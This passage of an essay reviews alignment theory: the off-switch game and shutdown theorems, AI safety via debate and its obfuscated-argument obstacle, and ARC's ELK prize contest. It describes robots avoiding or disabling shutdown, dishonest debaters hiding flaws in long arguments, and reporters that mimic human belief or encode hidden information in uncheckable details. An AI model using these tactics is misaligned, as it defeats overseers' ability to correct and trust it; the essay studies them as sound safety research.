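which beats acting only while $e$ is below 0.4. For the robot that is 95% sure, acting yields 9 and deferring yields 9.5 − 10e, so $e$ must be below 0.05. In general, a robot that gives the action a probability $p$ above one half of being good defers only while $e < 1 - p$. In other words, the human must be wrong less often than the robot expects to be, and a very confident robot will defer only to an almost faultless human. (*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) uses a similar two-valued version of the game.)

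Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were open about this. They analysed a human whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, and found a similar trade-off between her errors and the robot's uncertainty. Their example of misplaced deference is a self-driving car that gives an off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool. They also warned designers against making a robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless.

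The off-switch game is a simplified case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), with one decision and one button. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine learns to earn a reward that its designers have specified. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from someone's behaviour what reward they are pursuing. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the cooperative version a few months before the off-switch paper. In this version, a human and a robot play as partners. The human's reward function determines the score for both, but the robot does not know it at the start. The best joint strategies can involve the human teaching and the robot actively learning, so it is not always best for the human to behave as if she were alone.

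### What happens when the assumptions change

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked what happens if a programmer gives the robot a wrong idea of what people might want. In Carey's example, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which value is right. But in 10% of cases the programmer has made a sign error, and the robot believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or +54. Both values are larger than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human tells it. The human therefore loses 50 one time in twenty, an average loss of 2.5. She can never gain more than 2, so she loses on average whatever she does.

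Adding an off switch does not help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it. An instruction to stop gives this robot, at most, evidence about which of two good outcomes it will get. The theorem remains true, but it requires the robot's beliefs to be correct, and this robot's beliefs rule out the truth.

Carey then tried some repairs. Hard-wiring the robot to obey the switch gives the human an average of 0.9, until the robot finds a way to avoid the situations in which the switch operates. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when nothing is wrong. Compensating it for exactly what it would lose works if avoiding the switch leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if it leaves the robot slightly better off.

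A milder error can also do damage. Suppose the action in the earlier example has a 0.6 chance of being good, but the robot believes the chance is 0.95, and the human errs 20% of the time. The robot calculates that deferring yields an average of 7.5 and acting yields 9, so it acts. The true averages are 4 for deferring and 2 for acting. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), which Smitha Milli wrote with three of the original four authors, similarly concluded that a robot with a wrong model of human preferences or behaviour can be overconfident and obey less than it should.

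The guarantee can fail without any programming error. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example in which a hotel booking is worth anything from −10 to 90 to the human, with all values equally likely. Booking at once yields 40 on average, and asking someone whose answer is always right yields 40.5. Because the difference is so small, the robot books without asking if the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2%. The robot might mishear the human, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. Neth accepts that the robot may be acting sensibly given its beliefs. But designers then have to get those beliefs right, and much of the game's appeal was that they would not have to specify human preferences correctly in advance.

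Freedman and Gleave's 2022 post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* makes a broader version of this point. It shows that small changes to any of three assumptions can break the result: that the game is played once, that the human is rational, and that asking her doesn't reduce the payoff. In the worked example, the robot that is 60% sure will ask unless asking reduces the payoff by more than 4, but the robot that is 95% sure stops asking once the reduction exceeds 0.5.

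The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption while keeping a perfectly rational human. In their example, a robot has some code for deleting files. The human knows whether her operating system is old or new, and the robot knows which of the two the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

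| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, the human does best to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which yields an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The best joint strategy is for the robot to run old code without asking and ask only about new code. The human still refuses on the old system and agrees on the new one, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. In another example, Garber and colleagues found that the best robot deferred less often when the human had more information.

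Whether this is bad is debatable, since the robot is raising a score that it shares with the human. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes an earlier version of this disagreement, in which Milli and colleagues treated the behaviour of CIRL agents as a feature and Carey treated it as a bug. Garber and colleagues reply that a payoff function may leave out some of what the human cares about, in which case a robot that avoids shutdown to raise the score may be a worry.

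Some later work supports part of the original claim. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a robot that estimates a human's preferences from what she communicates. In this model, the robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational. If she is not, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. The model assumes that the robot and the human start with the same prior beliefs, which the paper's conclusion describes as unlikely in practice.

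In these papers, the robot does not always defer to the human. A robot that is quite unsure still defers to a fairly unreliable human, even when deferring has some drawback. The guarantee of deference is weakest when the robot is confident, but people would most want an off switch for a robot that is confident in wrong beliefs.

### Pessimistic theorems choose assumptions too

Theorems that make shutdown look difficult have the same weakness. *The shutdown problem* (2024), by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, proves that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines the conditions behind the first of Thornley's theorems, including that the agent does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards. Thorstad objects that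 the theorem leaves out the human's request to shut down. That request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and an agent that cares about human wishes would also care about whether it was defying them.

Thorstad finds a more doubtful premise in a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. Suppose one such function favours shutting down in a new situation. Swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to produces a function that favours staying on, if the agent cares enough about the distant future. The new function fits the training equally well, and the swap works for every such state, so adding more of these states can make shutdown arbitrarily unlikely. Thorstad answers that modern systems carry what they learn into new situations,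 so not every reward function that fits is equally likely.

These objections also rest on assumptions. Thorstad's point about requests comes from CIRL, which he calls "one standard solution to the shutdown problem". He mentions the objections to it only in a footnote that cites Neth. A robot with Carey's sign error would still ignore a shutdown request.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no agent maximising a single discounted stream of reward can meet all five of MIRI's requirements for corrigibility across a broad class of environments. It proposes using several rewards instead, ranked so that safety comes before the task. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a method for modifying any goal and claims that the method meets four of the five requirements, with an extension for the one about successors. These results need not conflict, because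 they make different claims about different constructions, but someone who saw only the first would think the problem much harder than someone who saw only the second.

Choosing the wrong assumptions can also lead researchers to train agents that perform worse. Building on Thornley's work, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents in 2026 to have no preference between longer and shorter runs of a game. In one of Thorstad's illustrations, pressing a button extends the game from two steps to five and lets the agent collect a second coin. An ordinary agent presses it, while an agent trained in this way chooses at random between the short game and the long one. The loss grows without limit as the coins available in the longer game increase, a drawback that Cullen and colleagues acknowledge. This loss may be acceptable if agents really do tend to resist shutdown, but much less so if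 that tendency comes mainly from the premises of a theorem.

### Theoretical cherry-picking

The finance scholar Paul Pfleiderer's essay *Chameleons* (2020), which had circulated since 2014, criticises "theoretical cherry-picking", or choosing assumptions because they deliver a particular result. The off-switch game shows how easily an author could do this and still have a valid proof. If the human errs 10% of the time and the robot is 60% sure that its action is good, deferring has an expected payoff of 5, compared with 2 for acting. An author who wanted the robot to defy the human could make it 95% sure instead, which raises the payoff to 8.5 for deferring and 9 for acting.

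Pfleiderer's "chameleon" is a model with doubtful assumptions whose conclusions people apply to the real world without enough scrutiny. In a passage quoted in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss 2014), Pfleiderer writes that the process begins with a "bookshelf model" whose assumptions are not unrealistic enough for readers to dismiss at once. The model's author may not be to blame, because a model becomes a chameleon through the way people use it, whereas cherry-picking happens when someone builds the model.

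The evidence that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cherry-picked their assumptions is weak. They were certainly looking for a positive result, and nobody outside the group knows which other models they tried. But their paper includes cases in which the robot does not defer, and at least one of their simplifications worked against them. An author choosing assumptions purely for the result would have included a penalty for disabling the switch, and their game has none. With a penalty of 1, acting in the worked example would be worth only 1, and the robot would defer at human error rates of up to 0.5 instead of 0.4.

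"The Off-Switch Game" also had a good reason to keep its model simple, which was to isolate one mechanism, the value to a machine of learning what a person wants. The later papers retain that mechanism. Carey's faulty robot ignores the human because her instructions cannot change its conclusion about what to do. Garber and colleagues prove that the robot can always defer without loss if the human already knows everything relevant that it knows.

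But the mechanism is only part of a solution. The game assumes a robot that already aims at what the human wants, and *Corrigibility Transformation* points out that building one is a difficult open problem. Real systems may also lack the right kind of uncertainty. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures, without proof, that they will more often have settled goals, and it acknowledges rival views. In the terms used earlier, the 2016 theorem is a success on an idealised problem, and it is little evidence of how hard the core problem is.

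According to Neth, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, treated the off-switch result in a 2019 book as an important step towards "provably beneficial AI". The paper's conclusion was more modest. It called uncertain agents a promising area for research and listed errors in the robot's model among the questions for future work. It also warned that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch and consult them before deciding.

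Three corrections appeared within about ten months of the original paper: one by Milli and colleagues, one by Carey, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which tried other models of human irrationality. Carey's paper later appeared at a conference on AI and ethics, and Neth's in *Philosophical Studies*. Open Philanthropy was among the funders of the original, but criticism also received funding, with MIRI supporting Carey's work.

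The corrections also reached people who write about shutdown. The survey *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes the original result together with the objections of Carey and of Milli and colleagues, and the 2018 review also mentions both objections. These are only two surveys, written by specialists who would be expected to know the objections. Total citation counts would not show how far the corrections spread among other readers, because they include both papers that repeat the theorem and papers that attack it.

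The usual form of publication bias does not seem to have stopped the critics from publishing. But their counterexamples are finished results, so we can infer little from them about what happens to failed attempts to prove, under weaker assumptions, that a robot will defer.

Carey wrote in 2017 that such a result should give the robot a small, verified shutdown module that can override its actions, and an incentive to keep that module even if the programmers have made mistakes elsewhere. Carey thought it "quite feasible" to describe systems like this within CIRL. Eight years later, Neth wrote that no one had yet solved the problem of making sure AI agents defer to people. The published papers do not show how many people had tried to solve it by then.

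## AI safety via debate: a theorem, an obstacle and its repairs

Some of the people who proved the first theorem about AI debate also reported where it failed, and later helped prove replacements. Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. People can train a system by rating its answers only while they can tell good answers from bad ones. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using a second system to point out what the person would miss.

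Two systems, Alice and Bob, each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things, and the game is zero-sum. If the question is where to go on holiday, Alice might say Alaska and Bob might say Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge follows this one line of argument without having to compare every destination. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

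### The 2018 theorem

To see how far debate could reach in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program $H$ that runs in polynomial time, measured here against the length of the question. If one debater may give the program a piece of evidence to check, it can settle any question in the class NP. Whether a large number has a factor below some limit is such a question, because a claimed factor is easy to check. Each further round of reply extends the range. With best play, Alice wins a debate on question $q$ exactly when

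$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1.$$

In words, she can choose an opening statement, and then a response to each of Bob's replies, so that the program rules for her whatever Bob says.

The theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with which optimal debate, over polynomially many statements, gives the right answer. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and most researchers believe it is far larger than NP. The proof is two sentences long because textbooks already characterise PSPACE by formulas of this kind.

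Suppose Alice overstates the number of primes below one million. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and because her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

The theorem assumes that:

- Both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. In the example, Bob has to know the true count for each half.
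- The debaters are real opponents and do not collude.
- The judge applies a fixed procedure without error.
- Each step has a definite answer. Irving and colleagues point out that their protocol for checking a long simulation fails if the steps are random, because Alice could choose a run of individually plausible accidents.

Irving and colleagues described the complexity results as analogies and said that only experiments could show whether debate works with people. Their own experiment used images of handwritten digits, with a small neural network as the judge. Two programs saw the whole image, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They did this by revealing one pixel at a time to the judge, which saw nothing else. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, it was right 88.9% of the time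 if the program arguing for the wrong digit had to name that digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time if that program could change its answer.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, reported what happened when people played the game. Barnes, whom Filan (2021) introduced in an interview as an OpenAI researcher, ran debates on physics problems with human debaters and judges. The judges had to pass a critical reasoning test and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate problems would be hard for them.

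Dishonest debaters soon found tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. When debaters evaded questions, the researchers made them state explicit claims, one of which became the subject of the next round. Some debaters used ambiguous words and chose the meaning later, so the researchers let opponents question the debater's teammate, who had not seen the rest of the debate. The researchers had no fix for one tactic: a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error in it, without either side knowing where the error was.

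Suppose an argument has 100 steps, exactly one of which is false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can only challenge a step at random, which finds the flaw 1% of the time. Checking 50 different steps finds it half the time. If the judge initially thought the argument was equally likely to be sound or to have one flaw, then after 50 steps have passed inspection, the judge should still give a one-in-three chance that it is flawed. A judge could read all 100 steps, but if each step rests on 100 more, and each of those on another 100, there are a million steps at the bottom, and a thousand checks would find a single flaw 0.1% of the time.

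An argument like this is not hard to make. To defend a false claim $F$, the liar picks a statement $A$ that has about a 50% chance of being true, and asserts both "$A$" and "if $A$, then $F$". Exactly one of those is false, and the liar doesn't need to know which one. Barnes and Christiano show how to split each of them again, which gives four claims with one false. After seven rounds of splitting in total, there are 128 claims, and only one is false.

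The honest debater can't simply tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about an honest argument. In both cases the judge sees a long argument, an opponent who doubts it but can't say where it fails, and spot checks that find no errors. Barnes and Christiano considered whether obfuscated arguments could be recognised by being long and fragile, or by differing from how anyone would really reach the belief. They concluded that honest arguments often have the same features.

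An argument is easier to check if it fails only when many of its steps are false. If ten of the 100 steps have to be false for the argument to fail, checking ten steps at random finds at least one false step in a failed argument about 67% of the time. This matters for one of the later repairs.

Barnes and Christiano say that Irving and others had raised the general worry years earlier that perfect play might demand too much computation. Their new claim was that people could readily exploit the weakness in natural language, apparently on every physics question they had studied. They gave examples but no success rates, and when a reader asked whether they had shown the arguments to other experts, the answer was "Not systematically".

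Barnes and Christiano greatly lowered their estimate of what debate can do. They wrote that if the debaters have only polynomial time, people can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which covers questions where a "yes" has a polynomial-length proof that a judge with access to random numbers can check. They published this on the AI Alignment Forum, a research discussion website, without peer review.

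### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) dropped the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. In one version of the protocol, Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation has $T$ steps, an honest debater needs time of order $T \log T$, and the number of human judgements is constant regardless of $T$. The honest side wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power, because Alice has to write out every step and Bob has time to check them all.

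People disagree and change their minds, so another version treats each human judgement as a chance event. It requires that the result not be too sensitive to those judgements. If the probability of a "yes" shifts by at most $\delta$ on every question put to people, the probability of the final answer may shift by less than $K\delta$, for some constant $K$. The number of human judgements then grows with $K^2$. "Constant" does not mean small, though. With the constants in the published protocol and $K = 1$, settling one disputed step could take about 20 million judgements. (Proofs like this seldom aim for small constants, and a machine-checked version uses different ones, so this is no forecast of the real cost.)

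Instead of unlimited computing power, the theorem assumes that the AI can write a complete argument that a person with enough time could check, and that both debaters can accurately predict what people would say about each step. This seems achievable for some work. One of the paper's examples is a review of whether caffeine helps students learn, in which Alice must justify including or excluding each study and Bob can dispute any of her decisions.

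It seems much less likely for knowledge that rests on experience. Barnes and Christiano observed that experts can be justifiably 90% confident of far more things than they could prove to a layperson step by step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) adds that an argument a person can check may be far too long for an AI to write out, even when the AI's own version is short.

The repair therefore works around the obstacle without removing it. A commenter on the 2020 post had suggested that both debaters write out their arguments in full and quote from each other's. The reply was that this works, but only for problems in MA. The 2023 theorems for proposed solutions also cover problems in MA, with human judgement added. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged the limit, cited the 2020 post, and asked whether some protocol could let an efficient honest debater win without a complete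 written argument.

### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) tried to answer that question by giving Bob an easier task. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns each one a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. She gains if she is right and loses if she is wrong.

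In the 100-step argument, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He can consistently reject the conclusion by saying that exactly one step is false and that each step has a 1% chance of being the false one. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so the step she picks is almost certainly true. Bob gave that step a 99% chance of being true, which is off by only one percentage point, so Alice earns almost nothing.

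The main theorem has two halves. If Alice's answers are often wrong, Bob has a strategy that lowers her average reward accordingly, and it needs only a limited multiple of Alice's own computing power. If Alice is honest, she can secure a positive reward against any Bob, provided she can answer every subclaim in her argument correctly and the argument is stable. An argument is stable with constant $\rho$ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong,

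$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

In the paper's example, the claim is that most studies find a drug effective, and two thirds of them do. At least a sixth of all the studies would have to have the opposite result to reverse the majority, and $\rho$ is 4. In a chain of 100 steps that must all hold, $\rho$ is 100, because 100 errors with a 1% chance each could be arranged so that exactly one always occurs.

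With $d$ levels of subclaims, training needs on the order of $\rho^d$ debates before it gives a useful signal. For the 100-step chain, that is about 100 debates, no better than challenging steps at random. If instead every claim splits into ten subclaims over three levels, there are 1,000 claims at the bottom, but with $\rho = 4$ training needs only around 64 debates. However, the bound on Bob's computation contains the factor $q \cdot 2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per claim. For $q = 10$ this is about 10 billion, so the method suits arguments that split into only a few parts at a time. The proof shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. The procedure that constructs it needs the true answers, so in practice training would have to find the strategy some other way.

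Questions that draw on many separate pieces of evidence may well have stable arguments, but mathematical proofs generally won't be stable. If Alice can find only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them, even the correct ones. This is safer than accepting lies, but supervisors would lose some true answers. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) say in their post *Prover-Estimator Debate* that they have not resolved whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

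Barnes replied to the post that she was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She thought the protocol does not solve the examples in the 2020 post. She argued that anyone can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the hard part was always to accept the honest ones. Jacob Pfau, who works on debate at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), thought the result should significantly change the views of most people who knew of the problem. They disagree mainly about what the problem was, and Barnes's reading matches the 2020 post, where the problem is how to distinguish honest arguments from obfuscated ones. But she conceded that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used poor tactics, and could have built more stable arguments from independent lines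 of evidence.

She also found the paper's title a bit misleading and expected it to change in the next version. The July 2026 version still has the same title, though the claim in its abstract is only to "mitigate" the problem. Someone who reads only titles could easily mistake this idealised result for a solution.

That version also corrects the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The theorem was wrong because the preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, whereas the corrected definition uses the overall probability of each subclaim. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, fixed it and joined as authors.

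### Experiments, and the theory of 2026

The 2025 paper cites three experimental studies from 2023 and 2024 as some evidence that debate helps judges on standard datasets. They provide little evidence about obfuscation. Irving wrote in the discussion of the 2025 post that experiments since 2020 had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem", and that too little detailed empirical work had followed as a result. A study that looks for obfuscated arguments and finds none is reassuring only if its debaters could make them and its judges saw enough long arguments.

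Barnes argued that experimenters should test whether debate gives the right answer with very high reliability. They usually test whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin, which requires many debates and leaves few resources for each one, so the debates are shallow. Suppose, with invented figures, that judges are right 60% of the time alone and 80% with debate. That would be a clear success and easy to publish, but the judges would still be wrong one time in five, and obfuscated arguments could account for all of those errors. A literature of honest positive results could therefore leave the 2020 obstacle untested.

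In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still described the central empirical question as how to turn their protocol into practical training experiments. UK AISI has posed some of the theoretical gaps as problems for outside researchers, with grants available. For instance, it asks whether someone can reduce the computation Bob needs or prove that it can't be reduced, and whether a new protocol could restore the counterarguments that prover-estimator debate gives up. This follows AISI's plan to draft the safety argument for an approach, look for holes, and state them as well-defined subproblems. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) drafted such an argument in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, and according to the prover-estimator paper, that argument has many more holes to fill.

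Other theorists have changed different assumptions. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the second debater. According to its abstract, debate needs two models of equal ability, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. Irving had conceded part of this in 2025, writing that a much stronger model may be able to make arguments that a weaker one cannot counter. *How to Avoid Debate* replaces debate with a proof system in which a single AI convinces a verifier, who consults human judgement on only a small part of the computation. Its guarantees hold even against a dishonest AI with unlimited computing power.

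*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves an impossibility theorem. A debater may want to prove a claim without revealing the evidence behind it, for example because the evidence is confidential. The paper shows that a debate with an efficient honest opponent reduces to a proof by a single AI, so a limit on hiding evidence in such proofs also applies to debate.

### Why this failure became public

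Barnes and Christiano looked for debate rules under which the honest debater wins, but found neither such rules nor a proof that none exist. Most failed attempts of this kind don't result in a paper, but this one led to at least two, for which there are several possible reasons.

One is that the same people kept working on the problem. Christiano co-wrote both the 2018 paper and the 2020 post. Irving co-wrote the 2018 paper, commented on drafts of the post, and worked on both repairs, first at Google DeepMind and then at AISI. Researchers who expect to return to a problem have more reason to record what went wrong. Debate may also keep its researchers because it regularly yields provable statements. John Wentworth has used debate as an example of the easy work he thinks the field favours.

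The theorem also gave critics a precise claim to examine. It assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, so Barnes and Christiano could describe the problem by stating what still held without that assumption. By contrast, outsiders know that MIRI's undisclosed project largely failed but cannot say which claim turned out to be false. The forum also helped by accepting a report with unfinished diagrams, no success rates and no solution, which a conference would probably have rejected. The first repair, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, did appear in the proceedings of a major machine learning conference, in 2024.

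But the failure also came out of an experiment. The researchers had recruited judges, run debates and kept examples, so they had something to show when they got stuck. A theorist who spends a year failing to prove that honest debaters win has much less to show. The case is therefore weak evidence that failed proofs get published, and it comes to mind because the failure is public. Nobody outside the projects knows how many protocols failed between 2020 and 2025.

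Whether readers of the theorem also hear about the obstacle depends on where they read. It is well known on the forums. The Alignment Newsletter used it as a headline in January 2021, *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*, and a copy of that post lists about 40 later posts and comments that link to it, up to December 2024.

The evidence from academic papers is less clear. Both repair papers discuss the obstacle, and *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) cites them both. But *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) starts from the 2018 result for debaters with unlimited computing power. It proves that for any problem such a debate can decide, the number of places in the transcript the judge needs to look at is only logarithmic in the length of the input. For an input of a million bits, that is a modest multiple of 20. The paper takes this to suggest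 that "effective oversight is achievable even for complex tasks". That conclusion does not follow for debaters with limited computing power, who may be unable to find the place where the judge should look.

A better measure than simple citation counts would be the share of papers citing the 2018 theorem that also mention obfuscated arguments or one of the repairs. An automatic count might treat the 2020 post as two works, because the 2023 paper credits it to Barnes and Christiano and the 2025 paper credits it to Barnes alone.

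## Eliciting latent knowledge: a contest that counted its failed proposals

Nobody knows how many debate protocols failed before the published repairs, but the number of proposals is known for a related problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for ideas on ELK. ARC was the research group of Paul Christiano, who had co-written both the debate theorem and the post on obfuscated arguments. It reported receiving 197 proposals and announced no solution.

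### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets the problem in a vault that holds a diamond. An AI operates the vault's defences. Its predictor forecasts what the camera will show after any given sequence of actions, and the AI picks a sequence whose forecast video looks good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so the AI might pick one in which a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would look the same as if the diamond were still there.

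But to forecast that video correctly, the predictor must have predicted that someone would tamper with the camera, so that information is somewhere in its internal state. The problem is to train a second component, the reporter, to read that state and truthfully answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

The obvious method is to train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to know the answer, but two different reporters would get perfect marks. A "direct translator" converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. The two agree whenever people aren't fooled, which covers all the training examples, and disagree when the tampering is too clever for people to notice. If the people labelling the examples make occasional mistakes, training favours the human simulator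 because it copies the mistakes.

A solution has to produce an honest reporter without adding much computation or making the predictor worse. Christiano and colleagues also wanted it to work in the worst case, meaning no matter how the predictor represents the world.

### How the builder and the breaker play

ARC worked on the problem as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker describes a possible situation, however unlikely, in which the method would produce a dishonest reporter. The builder can then argue that the situation makes no sense or propose another method.

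In the 2021 report, for example, the builder suggests that a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the camera, and label the videos with what really happened. A reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer would then get some answers wrong. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a viewer who checks for every trick a human could devise. This reporter passes the training but misses a trick that relies on physics no human knows. The builder then gives people AI assistants that do science to extend what they know. The breaker points out that training those assistants might take far more computation than training the predictor, in which case the predictor would still have knowledge that people and their assistants lack.

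Christiano and colleagues gave two main reasons for insisting on the worst case. A method that works on human-level systems might fail soon afterwards, leaving little time to find another. Researchers can also test many ideas on paper in the time it takes to build one.

The game also makes failures easier to publish. Unlike most failed proofs, a failed proposal comes with a counterexample showing why it failed, which the next builder can use. The counterexamples are not theorems, and ARC left most of them informal, assuming someone could make them precise if necessary.

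The standard is also strict, because a method loses if it fails in one conceivable world, even if it would work on every system anyone ever builds. Counting failures in this game could therefore make the practical problem look harder than it is, which is the opposite of the usual worry about publication bias.

### What the prizes rewarded

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between \$5,000 and \$50,000 for a training method that survived all the counterexamples ARC had described. An entry only had to force ARC to think of a new counterexample, even if it did not solve ELK. The top prize was for an idea that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or required a new idea to defeat.

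The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 32 prizes of \$5,000 to \$20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of \$1,000, for a total of \$274,000. Nobody won \$50,000. ARC's summary pairs each prizewinning approach with a counterexample, so the winning proposals also failed, though they were more instructive than the others. Someone who hears that the contest had 32 winners could easily think it produced solutions. The success rate is 0% if success means a solution, 16% if it means a prize, and 28% if it also includes honourable mentions.

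The most popular winning idea was to reward the reporter when its answers help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state, since honest answers should be useful. But a reporter could encode the same information in its choice of words. ARC thought such loopholes almost always exist, so it gave only honourable mentions to entries that failed this way. Better entries restricted the wording and required the answers to be consistent with one another. To break these, ARC had to assume that the reporter could encode information in plausible details that nobody can check, like events on the dark side of the moon. It considered this a substantial extra assumption, so those entries won prizes.

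ARC's list of prizes names 29 winning entries in six groups:

| Idea | Winning entries named | Counterexample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward answers that another AI finds useful | 16 | The answers carry a code in details that people can't check |
| Penalise the reporter for using too many parts of the predictor | 6 | Working out what people will believe may take fewer parts than working out the truth |
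| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | 3 | A predictor may acquire a completely new way of modelling the world, for which simulating people is easier than translating |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it | 2 | The best compression may itself rely on simulating people |
| Require similar answers when the predictor's state is similar | 1 | A tiny change in the state, like inserting "not" in a sentence, can mean a big change in the world |
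| Edit the predictor's state through the reporter and check that the results make sense | 1 | The edit can act as a signal for the reporter to give the answers people expect |

The results post covers about 90% of the submissions, grouped by family, including several approaches that won no prize. ARC did not publish all the entries, though it encouraged people to post their own. It also said that its judgements were often fuzzy and that missing out on a prize was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value. At least one entrant argued in an online discussion that ARC's counterexample did not apply to an entry that received an honourable mention.

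The prize rate also depended on when people entered. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that 25 people sent in 30 distinct proposals, and that eight of these people won a total of \$70,000. If the final totals include the first-round entries, and each of the eight won one prize, 27% of proposals won prizes in the first round and 14% afterwards. ARC admitted that its standards were slightly inconsistent between the two halves. Later entrants could also face a harder test, because their proposals had to handle any counterexample ARC had posted in the meantime.

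### What 197 failures can show

A known number of attempts allows a calculation that is impossible for most of alignment theory. Suppose each entry independently had the same probability $p$ of solving the problem. The largest $p$ that would still leave a 5% chance of no solution in 197 entries satisfies

$$(1-p)^{197} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/197} \approx 0.015.$$

The 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 1.5%. (For any large number of trials $n$ without a success, the bound is close to $3/n$.)

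This is compatible with a very tractable problem, even though it sounds discouraging. If each proposal had a 1% chance of success, a second contest of the same size would have an 86% chance of producing a solution, and few funders would hesitate to pay another \$274,000 for that.

The entries were also far from independent. ARC wrote that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge, and that most of them explored approaches it had already considered. Its summary describes nine main strategies and seven others. If those 16 are the real number of trials, the upper bound rises from 1.5% to 17%. Counting the tenth of submissions that the summary doesn't cover as 20 more ideas lowers the bound to 8%. Neither figure is right, since two versions of one idea are not exactly the same attempt, but together they show that the bound depends heavily on what counts as a separate attempt.

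The entrants also didn't all have the same chance of solving the problem. ARC wanted the contest to help newcomers understand it, and encouraged them to ask "dumb questions". If only ten entries (a hypothetical number) came from people with a realistic chance of solving it, the bound for those people would be 26%.

One entrant, whose proposals were good enough for a \$15,000 prize, estimated that devising them took 10 to 15 hours on top of earlier preparation. If all 197 entries took 15 hours each, the total was about 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work by one person. MIRI put many times that much work into agent foundations. The contest tested whether people could solve ELK in a few days, and is much weaker evidence of what a specialist could do in five years.

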